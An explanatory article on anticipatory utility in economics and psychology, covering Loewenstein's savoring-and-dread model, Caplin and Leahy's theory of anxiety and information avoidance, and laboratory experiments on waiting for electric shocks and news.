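# Anticipatory utility: savoring, dread and the timing of future outcomes

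## Loewenstein's 1987 model of savoring and dread

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or displeasure that a person feels now from thinking about a future outcome. Economists call the pleasure savoring and the displeasure dread. Both differ from consumption utility, which is the pleasure or displeasure of the outcome itself. A family that books a trip for August may start enjoying it in May, and a patient with a root canal on Friday may start suffering on Monday. If these feelings count toward the value of a future event, people can have good reason to delay a pleasure or to get a pain over with sooner.

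Anticipatory utility is a topic in intertemporal choice, the study in economics and psychology of trade-offs between costs and benefits at different dates. It is relevant to how people save, when they go to the doctor and whether they want to hear bad news early. The economist George Loewenstein formalized the idea in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), with a model for outcomes that are certain to occur. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the model to uncertain outcomes in 2001.

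### Discounted utility and the older idea

Loewenstein set out to amend the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. A person who follows this model discounts the consumption utility of each future period according to how far away it is, then adds up the results. With a discount rate r, utility k periods from now gets the weight 1/(1 + r)^k. At a rate of 10 percent a year, a pleasure worth 100 today is worth about 91 if it comes next year and about 39 if it comes in ten years.

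Two predictions follow for anyone with a positive discount rate. The person should take a pleasure at once, because it loses value with every day of delay, and put off a pain as long as possible, because delay shrinks it too. Under both predictions, the wait itself adds neither pleasure nor pain.

Samuelson did not present the discounted utility model as a description of how people behave, and he called its central assumption "completely arbitrary". Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula rather than to evidence. The model also reduced a century of psychological speculation about patience to one number, the discount rate.

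Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), distinguished pleasures of expectation from all others, which he called pleasures of enjoyment. William Stanley Jevons, one of the first economists to put Bentham's ideas into mathematics, gave expectation a larger role. In 1866 he wrote that every expected pleasure or pain produces a similar feeling in the present, weaker in proportion to its uncertainty and remoteness. In *The Theory of Political Economy* he added that this feeling changes little from one day to the next when an event is a year away, but sharpens daily when an important event is three days away. A 1905 book describes the same pattern in excitement about a vacation, which grows slowly for weeks and then quickly until the eve of departure. Loewenstein quoted the book as William Stanley Jevons's work, but Frederick and colleagues credit it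 to his son Herbert.

The two Jevonses explained saving by anticipation alone. In their view, people care only about how they feel now, and they save because the thought of future consumption pleases them more than the sacrifice hurts. Loewenstein's proposal is more moderate, since it keeps ordinary discounting and adds anticipation. Some evidence from outside the study of choice supports the broader claim that expectations affect present well-being. In *Memory and anticipation*, Knight and Gunatilaka added past income and expected future income to a statistical model of self-reported satisfaction in China, and found that the results fit the views of Bentham and Jevons better than Samuelson's. This correlation is weak evidence of causation, though, because cheerful people may simply expect to earn more.

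### A kiss, a shock and a hundred hamster cages

Loewenstein began with a survey of 30 undergraduates. Each student named the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid each of five outcomes: a kiss from a movie star of their choice, a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock, a gain of $4, a loss of $4 and a loss of $1,000. The students priced each outcome for six dates, from immediately to ten years away, assuming it was certain to occur. Dividing a student's price for a delayed outcome by their price for the immediate one gives its relative value. Under discounted utility, this value starts at 1 and can only fall as the delay grows.

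| Delay | Obtaining the kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | about 1.0 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | about 1.0 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | about 1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

On average, the students would pay most for a kiss three days away, and they valued even a kiss a year away more than an immediate one. They would pay the same to avoid a shock whether it was immediate or up to three days away, but more to avoid a later one, and almost twice as much if it was ten years away. The same students discounted delayed gains and losses of money in the usual way. At ten years, the $4 gain kept 0.21 of its immediate value, the $4 loss 0.32 and the $1,000 loss 0.68.

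Loewenstein chose the kiss carefully because people also delay pleasures for reasons unrelated to savoring. One is planning, as when a diner fasts before a feast to enjoy it more. He suggested that some preparation, such as gargling, might improve a kiss too, but after the first day, two more days of preparation would probably add little. Another reason is scarcity, as when someone saves raspberries for the winter, when none are available. A movie star's kiss is just as scarce today as it will be in three days. The pleasure of looking forward to the kiss is therefore the most likely explanation for delaying it.

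The numbers behind the curve are less reliable than they look. The peak value, 1.78, has a standard error of 0.487, so it is less than two standard errors above 1. With 30 respondents, an error that large implies answers so varied that a few students willing to pay several times more for a later kiss could have produced much of the peak. The 24-hour value, 1.59 with a standard error of 0.280, is somewhat more reliable. Also, nobody in the survey received a kiss or a shock. Loewenstein answered this objection by citing earlier experiments in which people facing real shocks also tended to choose the earlier one.

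In another survey, Loewenstein asked 37 people for the lowest wage they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages at a psychology laboratory. They would be paid immediately, whenever the work was to be done. Someone who discounts the future should ask for less if the work is a year away, because the unpleasantness is delayed. But the average wage requested rose from $30 for work within the next week to $37 for work a year later, and only two people asked for less to delay the work. This is better evidence than the kiss survey because so few people showed the opposite preference, but it is still a questionnaire with a small group.

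### Building the model

The model concerns one future event that begins at time T, lasts for a duration L, and yields consumption utility at a constant rate U. Time 0 is the moment of choice.

Anticipation comes first. At any moment t during the wait, the person looks ahead at the whole event and feels some fraction of it now. The strength of that feeling depends on α, the vividness of the outcome, and it fades with distance at a rate δ. Adding up the contributions from every moment of the event gives the anticipatory utility felt at time t:

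A(t) = (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t))

The last factor is small and nearly flat when the event is far off and climbs ever faster as the event approaches, which matches Jevons's observation. The factor before it rises with L, so a longer vacation gives more to look forward to.

The person feels A(t) at every moment of the wait, and these feelings are themselves spread over time. The next step is therefore to add them up from 0 to T, discounting each at the ordinary rate r. The event itself, discounted in the same way, comes last. The value at time 0 of an event that starts at T is

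V(T) = U × [ α(1 − e^(−δL)) / (δ(δ − r)) × (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) + (1/r)(1 − e^(−rL)) × e^(−rT) ]

with anticipation in the first term and consumption in the second.

δ and r are easy to confuse because both reduce the influence of distant events. The discount rate r governs how much weight a person gives to future utility in a decision, whereas δ governs how much of a future event the person feels today. Loewenstein assumed that δ is larger than r. The future can affect a decision long before it stirs any feeling, as when people pay into pensions for decades without pleasure or dread at the thought of old age.

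When does a delay pay? Suppose the event could start right now, and consider moving it back by an instant. The person gains an instant of anticipation at full, eve-of-the-event strength, which is worth (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) per unit of time. The cost is that the whole event slides one instant further away, and discounting takes U × (1 − e^(−rL)) per unit of time. Delay is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the cost:

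(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

For a very brief event, 1 − e^(−δL) and 1 − e^(−rL) are almost exactly δL and rL, so the condition simplifies to α > r. A short pleasure is worth postponing if a day of anticipation at its most intense adds more value than a day's discounting removes.

Long events are less likely to meet the condition, because their later stretches are too far ahead to add much to anticipation, while discounting applies to every stretch. The model therefore predicts that people will delay kisses and expensive dinners but take a lasting improvement, such as a better apartment, as soon as they can. Likewise, Loewenstein observed that people will always want to defer a lasting harm such as the loss of a leg, however much they dread it.

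### A worked example

Take a brief pleasure with r = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.3 per day. These values are for illustration only, and the discount rate is far higher than anyone would use for money. An α of 0.3 means that on the eve of the event, a full day of anticipation is worth 30 percent of the event itself. Relative to having the pleasure immediately, its value after a wait of T days is

1.667e^(−0.05T) − 0.667e^(−0.5T)

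| Wait in days | Event itself | Anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The total peaks just after day 3 at about 1.29 and drops back to 1 shortly after day 10. This person discounts the future steeply throughout, yet prefers to wait three days. An economist who saw only that preference and didn't know about anticipation would infer a discount rate of about minus 8 percent a day. Loewenstein therefore reserved "discounting" for the weight on future utility and used "devaluing" for what an observer sees.

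Duration matters here too. With the same three rates, the case for delay disappears once the event lasts longer than about eighteen days.

For a pain, the curve turns upside down and the totals in the table become costs. Three days is the worst wait, because the patient suffers most of the dread and discounting reduces the pain only a little. If the pain must come within a week, going today costs 1 and waiting until the end of the week costs 1.15, so going today is better. If it can wait twenty days, waiting that long costs only 0.61. Because the cost rises to a single peak and then falls, the best date is always either today or the last possible day. The patient should go today if the deadline falls before the ten-day mark and wait until the last day if it falls after.

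Loewenstein saw this pattern in how people schedule dentist visits. They put off the visit as long as nobody presses them, but when a reminder card arrives, they ask for the first free appointment. Discounted utility cannot explain why they then want to go as soon as possible. The more vivid and brief the pain, the more distant a deadline can be and still make people go at once. Loewenstein drew the reminder card example from everyday observation and did not test it.

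### Dread that does not fade

The ten-day mark exists only because dread fades with distance. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use a simpler assumption in a paper on waiting in biology, economics and machine learning. In their version a pending loss costs a constant amount κ per unit of time, as a fraction of the loss, however far off it is. Written with the same r as above, the total cost of a loss due at time T, relative to taking it now, is

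e^(−rT) + (κ/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

If κ is smaller than r, postponing a loss always lowers its cost, but by less than it would without dread, and the cost falls toward κ/r rather than zero. Such a person seems merely to discount losses less steeply than gains, a common finding in experiments. If κ is larger than r, the cost rises with delay toward κ/r, which is now above 1 (1.5 when r = 0.05 and κ = 0.075). The person therefore prefers to take the loss at once, however long the delay on offer.

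In Loewenstein's model, most of the dread comes in the last few days before the event. Moving a dental appointment from next month to next year therefore mainly postpones the same few bad days, and discounting reduces the weight of both those days and the drilling. In the constant-dread version, each added month of waiting is another month of suffering. The two versions agree for short waits, since the disutility of delay initially rises at α − r in one and κ − r in the other, so only choices with distant deadlines can distinguish them.

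The dentist's patients, who procrastinate happily until the card comes, fit fading dread. The survey answers about the shock can't alone settle whether dread is constant or fades, because both formulas fit them. The answers were still rising at ten years, as constant dread would predict, and Tannira and Bettencourt's formula matches the students' averages. With r = 0.3 and κ = 0.565 per year, it gives 1.00 at three days, 1.23 at one year and 1.84 at ten years. Loewenstein's formula comes within about a hundredth of the same figures if dread fades slowly enough (for example, with r = 0.05, δ = 0.14 and α = 0.31 per year).

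Loewenstein's model has more trouble with the kiss. Delaying it by three hours raised its value by 30 percent, but the value rose much more slowly as the delay grew to three days. His formula produces that pattern only if anticipation fades within a day or so, but then dread of a shock could not keep growing over ten years. Perhaps δ depends on the kind of outcome, although he described it as a measure of how preoccupied a person is with the future, which suggests one δ per person. Or perhaps the averages blend students who felt very differently. Constant anticipation doesn't fit the kiss data either. If savoring outweighed discounting at every delay, people would put off the kiss forever, but the students valued a kiss ten years away at only 0.64 times the value of an immediate one.

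### Plans that keep slipping

In the worked example, the person plans on day 0 to enjoy the pleasure on day 3. When day 3 arrives, the choice is the same as it was on day 0, with a value of 1 for now and 1.29 for three days later, so the person has the same reason to wait again. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if a person prefers it now but will want to abandon it later, despite learning nothing new. In the familiar kind of time inconsistency, someone resolves to save and then splurges. Loewenstein used the term reverse time inconsistency for cases like this one, where a person plans to indulge but then puts it off.

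Loewenstein's best illustration is Halloween candy. Some children hoard it because they enjoy looking forward to eating it, and end up throwing it away stale. Adults do much the same with good wine and vacation days they say they badly need.

Loewenstein's main explanation for why people don't always keep postponing pleasures is that savoring depends on belief. Someone who has already put off drinking a bottle of wine may not believe they will drink it on the new date. If they don't, they can't savor the prospect, so they lose the motive to delay again. Reservations and promises to other people also help people keep to their plans.

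Such commitments can leave a person better off. The economist Bushong (2025) illustrates this with a vacation package in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*. Suppose the trip is worth its price only if the months of looking forward to it count as part of the benefit. If the buyer can cancel for a nearly full refund until the day before, she will cancel then, because the savoring is over and the trip alone is not worth the money. If she foresees this, she cannot look forward to the trip, so she does not buy it. If the package is nonrefundable, she buys it, looks forward to the trip and goes.

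Plans about pain also change over time. In the worked example, a patient who has twenty days to see the dentist intends to wait until the end. After about ten days, going at once has become preferable to waiting, so the patient calls the dentist early.

### Several pleasures at once

So far the model covers a single event, but people usually plan several. Loewenstein asked 37 undergraduates to choose between having dinner at a fancy French restaurant this weekend and having it next weekend, with meals at home on the other weekends. As one would expect from savoring, 84 percent chose the later dinner. When he repeated the choice but added a fancy lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57 percent chose to have the French dinner on the first weekend.

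The lobster is common to both options, so under discounted utility it should not affect the preference. Loewenstein explained the switch by assuming that total well-being at each moment has diminishing returns. With lobster to come in week three, week two is already pleasant because the lobster is near. Week one is less pleasant, so a French dinner adds the most then.

A few years later, Loewenstein explained the same data differently. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, attribute the pattern to a taste for spreading good things evenly over a period. They report the second figure as 54 percent, a difference of one student. They also found that the way a choice was presented strongly affected people's preferences. Among Harvard undergraduates who liked French food better than Greek, 80 percent preferred a French dinner in one month to the same dinner in two. When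 the choice included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57 percent put the French one last. Listing a dinner at home had a similar effect.

The choice made by the 80 percent does not refute savoring, because a month may already be well past the best delay. The framing result is a stronger objection. The 1987 question also listed the meals at home, so some of the 84 percent may have been responding to an improving sequence rather than to the pleasure of a week's wait.

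### Saving and the measurement of patience

If anticipation differs between goods, the discount rates that economists infer from behavior will differ too. Loewenstein's example was a well-known estimate based on how much extra people pay for an efficient air conditioner. The savings on electricity arrive in small monthly amounts that people don't look forward to, so the estimated discount rate is high. The same household might seem very patient about a trip. Loewenstein concluded that a rate measured in one setting does not apply in another.

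Loewenstein also used the model to explain why many retired people continue to accumulate wealth, although standard theory implies that they should spend it. He called wealth a "licence to savour" all the things it could buy. Dread also contributes, because the fear of running short of money grows vivid as retirement nears, and saving relieves it. In interviews about saving, some people seemed unable to save for retirement in the abstract but could save for a retirement condominium they could picture. These are plausible explanations of known facts, but the wish to leave bequests and uncertainty about lifespan explain much of the same behavior.

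Loewenstein also assumes that waiting for something good is pleasant. Frederick and colleagues point out that such waits are sometimes pleasurable and sometimes frustrating, and in 2002 they knew of no research on what makes the difference. The model also leaves out uncertainty. The students in the survey knew that the shock was coming, whereas a patient waiting for a biopsy result does not know what it will be, and much of the distress comes from not knowing. Caplin and Leahy's theory of anxiety covers this case.

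## Caplin and Leahy's 2001 theory of anxiety about uncertain outcomes

Some patients waiting for a biopsy result beg for it, while others put off the phone call. Loewenstein's model explains neither if it is extended to uncertain outcomes in the simplest way, by multiplying dread by probability. If a definite diagnosis of cancer would cause 100 units of dread, a 10 percent chance of it causes 10. Getting the result early brings a 10 percent chance of 100 units, which also averages 10, so the patient has no emotional reason to want the result sooner or later. To explain either preference, feelings must depend on the whole range of possible outcomes and not be simply proportional to probability.

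In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) accounted for anxiety about uncertain outcomes by changing what counts as a prize. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, prizes are physical outcomes such as money or health. A person gives each outcome a utility, weights that utility by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Caplin and Leahy kept this procedure but included states of mind among the prizes, so that weeks of worry before a diagnosis count as well as the diagnosis.

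With two periods, the value of an option is

V = u1(φ(z, l)) + E[u2]

Here z is today's prize and l is the lottery of possible later outcomes and their probabilities. The function φ turns the two into a present feeling. If z is a quiet evening at home and l is a 10 percent chance of bad news tomorrow, φ(z, l) is the person's state of mind that evening. The function u1 measures how good or bad that state is, and E[u2] is the average utility of what happens tomorrow. In the lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) describes φ as a production function for inner states. Because φ is separate from u1, the model can represent two people who feel the same suspense before a match, even if one loves it and the other hates it.

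### A gamble that looks better later

Suppose someone must choose between a safe option worth 50 units of utility and a gamble with equal chances of yielding 0 or 110, for an expected utility of 55. Waiting for the gamble causes anxiety that lowers utility by 10. Before the wait, the person prefers the safe option, by 50 to 45. Once the anxious wait is over, the person prefers the gamble, by 55 to 50, because the anxiety is in the past whatever they now choose.

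The switch is time-inconsistent because the person has learned nothing new in the meantime. Planning to take the safe option does not help someone who foresees the switch, because they expect to gamble in the end. They worry anyway and get 45. They would therefore give up as much as 5 to be bound to the safe option in advance.

In Caplin and Leahy's example, a vacation may no longer seem worth the trouble once the pleasure of looking forward to it is over. A nonrefundable booking, like the one in Bushong's example, commits the traveler in advance.

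### Anxiety, risk aversion and the price of safety

Anxiety is easy to confuse with risk aversion because both make people prefer safe options, but anxiety depends on there being time between the choice and the result. A risk-averse person turns down a fair bet because losing would lower their utility by more than winning would raise it, and would do so even if the coin landed a second later. The person in the example above would take the gamble if it paid out at once, and rejects it only because of the wait.

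Caplin and Leahy's application to asset prices depends on this difference. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 next year and a share will be worth 80 or 120 with equal chances. If investors are neutral toward risk and do not discount the future, both should sell for 100. But if a year of worrying about the share is as bad for its owner as losing 4, investors will pay only 96 for it. The share will then return a little over 4 percent on average, while the bond returns nothing. Investors accept the bond's lower return to avoid the worry, and risky assets must offer a higher return to compensate for it.

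Anxiety could help explain the equity premium, the large gap between the average returns on shares and on safe bonds. In 2011 Caplin still presented this idea to an audience as a question. Ordinary risk aversion also raises the average returns on risky assets, so the gap alone is not evidence of anxiety. A better test would be whether prices respond to something that matters only if investors feel anxiety, such as how long they must live with the uncertainty.

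### Possibility or probability?

The theory does not specify φ, and its predictions depend heavily on how anxiety changes with probability. Caplin and Leahy suggest that anxiety depends more on whether a bad outcome is possible than on how probable it is. They cite experiments with electric shocks, including one by Monat, Averill and Lazarus (1972), in which the stated chance of a shock had little effect on people's arousal.

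Choices about shocks show a similar insensitivity to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found that people would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a brief, painful shock, and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. These hypothetical prices don't measure feelings, but they fit the idea that a vivid threat is frightening even when it is improbable.

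Later experiments on arousal suggest the opposite. Ring and Kaernbach (2015), in *Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations*, had 32 students play 60 rounds of a card game. In each round, the student drew a card numbered 1 to 10, knowing whether the higher or lower card would win. Seven seconds later the computer's card appeared, and a student who lost had a 50 percent chance of a shock. The student could therefore tell from the first card drawn in each round how likely a shock was, from 0 to 50 percent. During the wait, skin conductance, a measure of sweating and so of arousal, rose linearly with that chance.

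Ring and Kaernbach blame the design of the older studies for the conflict. In one of them, Bankart and Elliott gave four groups of men eight shocks each, spread over 8, 11, 16 or 32 trials, and found no difference in skin conductance. Each man experienced only one frequency of shocks, so he had nothing to compare it with, and he may have assumed that a rarer shock would be worse. This is a good reason to doubt that people are insensitive to differences in probability. But a patient awaiting a biopsy result also faces one risk rather than sixty in a row, so the older design may be closer to ordinary life.

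Another possibility is that people find uncertainty itself stressful. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 people guessed, over 320 trials, whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen. Every snake came with a painful shock, and the odds changed every few dozen trials. Reported stress, pupil size and skin conductance all tended to be highest when a participant's estimated chance of a shock was around 50 percent, and lower when a shock was more likely.

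This is consistent with the card game, in which the chance of a shock never went above 50 percent. But it conflicts with an earlier experiment that Ring and Kaernbach cite, in which skin conductance kept rising as the chance went from 0 to 33, 66 and 100 percent. The guessing task may explain part of the difference. Participants had to predict whether there would be a snake, which is hardest at even odds, and that difficulty may have caused some of their stress.

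### Whether to take the test

The shape of the anxiety function also determines whether a person wants to learn the outcome early. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of bad news and can take a perfectly accurate test, but cannot act on the result. After the test, the chance is either 0 or 100 percent. The table compares four possible anxiety functions, where p is the chance of bad news.

| Cost of anxiety | Without the test | Expected cost with the test |
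|---|---|---|
| 100 whenever p is above zero | 100 | 10 |
| 100p | 10 | 10 |
| 100p² | 1 | 10 |
| 400p(1 − p) | 36 | 0 |

If any possibility of illness causes full anxiety, the patient should rush to be tested, because nine times out of ten the test ends the worry. The same is true if anxiety peaks at even odds, although the last row omits the dread that follows a bad result. Only the squared function produces information avoidance. With that function, the patient feels little anxiety about a small risk but a great deal about certain illness, so the test raises expected anxiety from 1 to 10.

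Caplin and Leahy's suggestion about possibility is therefore hard to reconcile with one of the main facts a theory of anxiety should explain, which is that people sometimes refuse free and useful news, as when they decline genetic tests. They can account for this avoidance with a different curve, but then small risks should cause little anxiety.

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, used their framework to work out when patients will avoid the doctor. Patients in his model weigh the fear of bad news against the better treatment that a diagnosis allows, and they avoid the doctor when the condition may be serious. Minor news changes beliefs only a little, and almost any curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so expected anxiety barely rises. With the squared function, a test that moves the risk from 10 percent to either 9 or 11 percent raises expected anxiety by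 0.01, whereas the full test raises it by 9. A woman may therefore see a doctor about an inflammation but not about a lump in her breast. A model without anxiety would predict the opposite, because she has more to gain from treatment of the lump. Kőszegi's model also predicts that patients will not avoid tests for conditions that doctors can cure completely, because no diagnosis is then bad news.

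Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, considered a patient who wants the most accurate test available when probably healthy but refuses accurate tests when probably ill. They proved that no anxiety function can explain both choices if the patient updates beliefs correctly.

A full test always ends in certainty, so its expected value, plotted against the patient's initial belief, is a straight line. A vaguer test can move a patient who is probably healthy to any belief between certain health and certain illness. If such a patient still prefers the full test to every vaguer one, the value of holding any of those beliefs must lie below the line, so the full test must also be better for a patient who is probably ill.

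The proof still allows for a patient who takes the full test when probably healthy and refuses it when probably ill. An S-shaped curve can produce this behavior, but while probably healthy, the patient would prefer some less precise test to the full one. Doctors rarely offer that choice, so ordinary medical behavior may not reveal the preference.

People can also avoid news because they are not thinking about the risk. In an experiment by Averill and Rosenn, some people listened to music instead of listening for a signal that warned of a shock. Caplin models this by treating fear as the product of attention, probability and severity. Suppose a screening program cuts a patient's risk from 10 to 5 percent but also reminds the patient of the disease. Fear rises only if attention more than doubles. If the program cuts the risk only to 8 percent, fear rises if attention increases by more than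 25 percent. An alarming health campaign can therefore discourage people from acting, particularly when the action reduces the risk only slightly. This explanation is compatible with people feeling anxious about a mere possibility, since a risk that never comes to mind causes no anxiety.

### Pope's objection and the Kreps–Porteus model

Caplin and Leahy's theory relies on the substitution axiom, under which swapping two prizes that a person likes equally inside a larger lottery should make no difference to them. The economist Robin Pope objected that this ignores the time before people learn the outcome. Hope and fear exist only while the result is unknown, and they depend on the lottery as a whole, so changing one part can change how the person feels about all of it.

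Caplin and Leahy replied that their prizes already include feelings such as hope and fear. If a prize completely describes a person's state of mind, combining it with other prizes cannot add more of these feelings. Caplin called the axiom "as reasonable as ever" in this setting.

Pope, in *Reconciliation with the Utility of Chance by Elaborated Outcomes*, rejects this kind of repair, which Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz had proposed in the 1950s. Pope argues that writing emotions into the outcomes makes it impossible to derive expected utility from its usual axioms. One difficulty is that the axioms require people to rank every mixture of prizes, and once beliefs are part of the prizes, some mixtures cannot occur. Caplin's slides include one in which a person thinks two outcomes are equally likely although one happens 90 percent of the time, a choice that nobody with correct beliefs could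 face. Caplin treats such rankings as thought experiments, which may be acceptable but means that choices alone cannot confirm the axiom. The formula for V is still usable as a hypothesis about behavior, but it has less logical support than expected utility has for ordinary prizes.

Caplin recalls in *Anticipatory Utility*, an overview of this research, that many theorists had a more basic complaint. They thought it "against the rules" to model forces such as fear, which affect choices indirectly. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus had avoided this problem in 1978 with a theory that does not mention feelings. In their model, people can care about when uncertainty ends even if the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. Some want to know early and others late, depending on the curvature of a function that converts the value of the future into value today.

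The resulting attitudes to news can look like those in Caplin and Leahy's theory. But Kreps and Porteus assumed that people carry out their plans. If someone will prefer the gamble to the safe 50 when the time comes, they must also prefer it beforehand, given the same circumstances today. The switch from 50 against 45 to 55 against 50 is therefore impossible in their model.

### Expectations that sustain themselves

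Caplin and Leahy's formula adds feelings and outcomes together, but neither affects the other. By the time the person chooses, past anxiety is a fixed amount that cannot change which option is better. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) dropped this restriction, so that what people expected can change what they want. In that model, people predict their own behavior correctly, so they can keep an expectation only if, having formed it, they would want to act on it.

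More than one expectation can pass that test. In Kőszegi's numerical example, someone who expects option A gets 3 from choosing A and 2 from choosing B, while someone who expects B gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Each person therefore chooses the option they expected. The person who expects B gets only 1, although expecting and choosing A would have given 3, because the expectation is already fixed by the time of the choice.

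In one of Kőszegi's examples, a shopper is looking at a pair of shoes. Going home without them feels like a loss if she expected to buy them, and spending the money feels like a loss if she expected to keep it. Since losses weigh more than gains, at some prices she will do whatever she expected to do. Pessimism can similarly sustain itself, because people who expect little from life may lack the energy to study or exercise, and then get the poor results they expected.

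Kőszegi also showed that feelings about the future can make people want information even if they don't mind uncertainty while it lasts. An employee who knows that her bonus will be either $10,000 or $20,000 may ask for the exact amount now to avoid disappointment on payday. But partial news can be worse than none. A job seeker who learns that she won't get the mediocre job is left hoping for the great one and may be crushed if she gets the worst.

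### Should a central bank withhold bad news?

If beliefs affect well-being directly, someone who controls information can help or hurt people just by sharing it. Caplin and Leahy give the example of a central bank that knows of coming economic trouble. Announcing it early would make the public anxious for longer, so the bank may do more good by withholding the news.

But people can use the warning. They might save more, put off buying a house or look for a safer job, and those benefits may outweigh weeks of worry. The bank also cannot withhold only bad news for long, because the public will learn to treat silence as bad news. To keep people believing that the chance of trouble is 10 percent, it must also stay silent in the 90 percent of cases in which it could have reassured them. With the squared anxiety function, constant silence is still kinder, producing average anxiety of 1 instead of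 10. If people worry equally about any chance of trouble, average anxiety is 100 under silence and 10 under openness.

The bank would therefore need to know how the public feels about uncertainty. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, show that the usual economic method of inferring preferences from choices cannot reveal this, because people who do not control what the bank tells them make no choice that shows whether they would rather know. As Eliaz and Spiegler describe it, the 2004 model has a doctor and two types of patient, one that wants to stay close to their original beliefs and one that wants to know. Patients can tell the doctor which type they are. A central bank makes one announcement to everybody, so it cannot spare the anxious without also keeping the news from people who want it.

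## Laboratory experiments on waiting for pain, pleasure and news

The students in Loewenstein's survey put a price on a hypothetical shock. Later experiments used real shocks and let people accept extra pain in exchange for a shorter wait. Others offered people unwelcome news and recorded who turned it down.

### Paying with pain for a shorter wait

In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of 32 people waiting for electric shocks to the foot. At first the participants waited for each shock without making any decisions. Afterwards they chose between pairs of shocks, such as a stronger one after 3 seconds or a weaker one after 27. Nine of the 32 chose stronger shocks to shorten the wait. Discounted utility cannot explain this choice, because the shock they rejected was both weaker and later.

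In these nine people, activity in brain areas that respond to pain rose faster during the wait than it did in the other participants. The scans came before the choices, so making or justifying a decision did not cause the difference. The difference is also evidence of dread that doesn't depend on what people say about their feelings. Berns and colleagues concluded that dread comes partly from attention to the expected sensation, not only from fear. But a scan cannot measure how unpleasant a wait is. The scans also cannot show that the activity caused the choices, since a general sensitivity to pain could produce both.

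Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, tested longer waits. Each of 35 people made 190 choices between bursts of shocks to the hand, delayed by up to about 15 minutes. The sooner burst was more painful in half the choices, so someone who cared only about the amount of pain would have picked the sooner burst half the time. Participants, excluding two who did not find the shocks unpleasant, picked it 71 percent of the time.

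That average combines people with very different preferences. Eight always chose the sooner shocks, however many there were. Of the other 25, twelve tended to prefer sooner pain, seven ignored the timing and four preferred to wait. The last two wanted to avoid a short delay but were happy with a long one.

The wording of the options also affected what participants chose. When Story and colleagues described the options as extra shocks above a minimum, participants chose the sooner burst 74 percent of the time. When they described the same options as relief from a maximum, the figure fell to 67 percent.

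### How dread builds up

In a second experiment, 30 people chose between two imaginary painful dental appointments, one today and one up to 237 days away. They knew that the date would not affect their dental health. They chose the later appointment only 38 percent of the time, although it was the less painful one in half of the choices.

Story and colleagues then compared several formulas, including one with constant dread and one with dread that rises as the pain approaches. The formula with rising dread fitted the choices best in both experiments.

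This seems to favor Loewenstein's model over Tannira and Bettencourt's, in which dread is constant. But Tannira and Bettencourt also discount future dread, and Story and colleagues tested constant dread without discounting. Suppose a wait lasts three periods and discounting removes 10 percent per period. Constant dread of 1 per period then adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81. Dread that rises toward the event at a matching rate, with no discounting, adds up to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1. The totals match for waits of any length, so choices about when to take a single pain cannot distinguish the two accounts. Physical measurements, however, support rising dread. Story and colleagues cite experiments in which heart rate and sweating rose roughly exponentially just before an expected shock.

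In Loewenstein's model, the disutility of waiting peaks and then falls. Only two of the 25 people in the shock experiment showed this pattern, and none of the 30 in the dental experiment did. These results fit poorly with his example of patients who happily put off the dentist until a reminder card comes. One possible reason is that the participants had to book a date at once, whereas a patient who has booked nothing can avoid thinking about the visit.

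The main limit of these experiments is that the real waits were short. Someone waiting 27 seconds in a scanner for a shock has little else to think about, while someone facing surgery in six weeks may be distracted by work for hours but may also lose sleep over the operation. Story and colleagues found curves of a similar shape for minutes and for months, which suggests the pattern may hold for longer waits. But the waits of months were hypothetical, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel over eight months.

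### Savoring mixed with impatience

Dawson and Johnson (2026) note in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* that experiments show much less savoring than dread. In *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, Hardisty and Weber (2020) offer an explanation based on three main and twelve supplementary studies: people enjoy imagining a good event but dislike waiting for it, whereas they dislike both imagining a bad event and waiting for it.

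Suppose the thought of a good event is worth 5 units, the thought of a bad event is worth −5, and waiting for either adds −4. Anticipating the good event is then worth 1 and anticipating the bad event is worth −9, although the two events provoke equally strong feelings. This would explain why people usually want good things at once even though they can savor them, and why they are less eager to postpone bad things.

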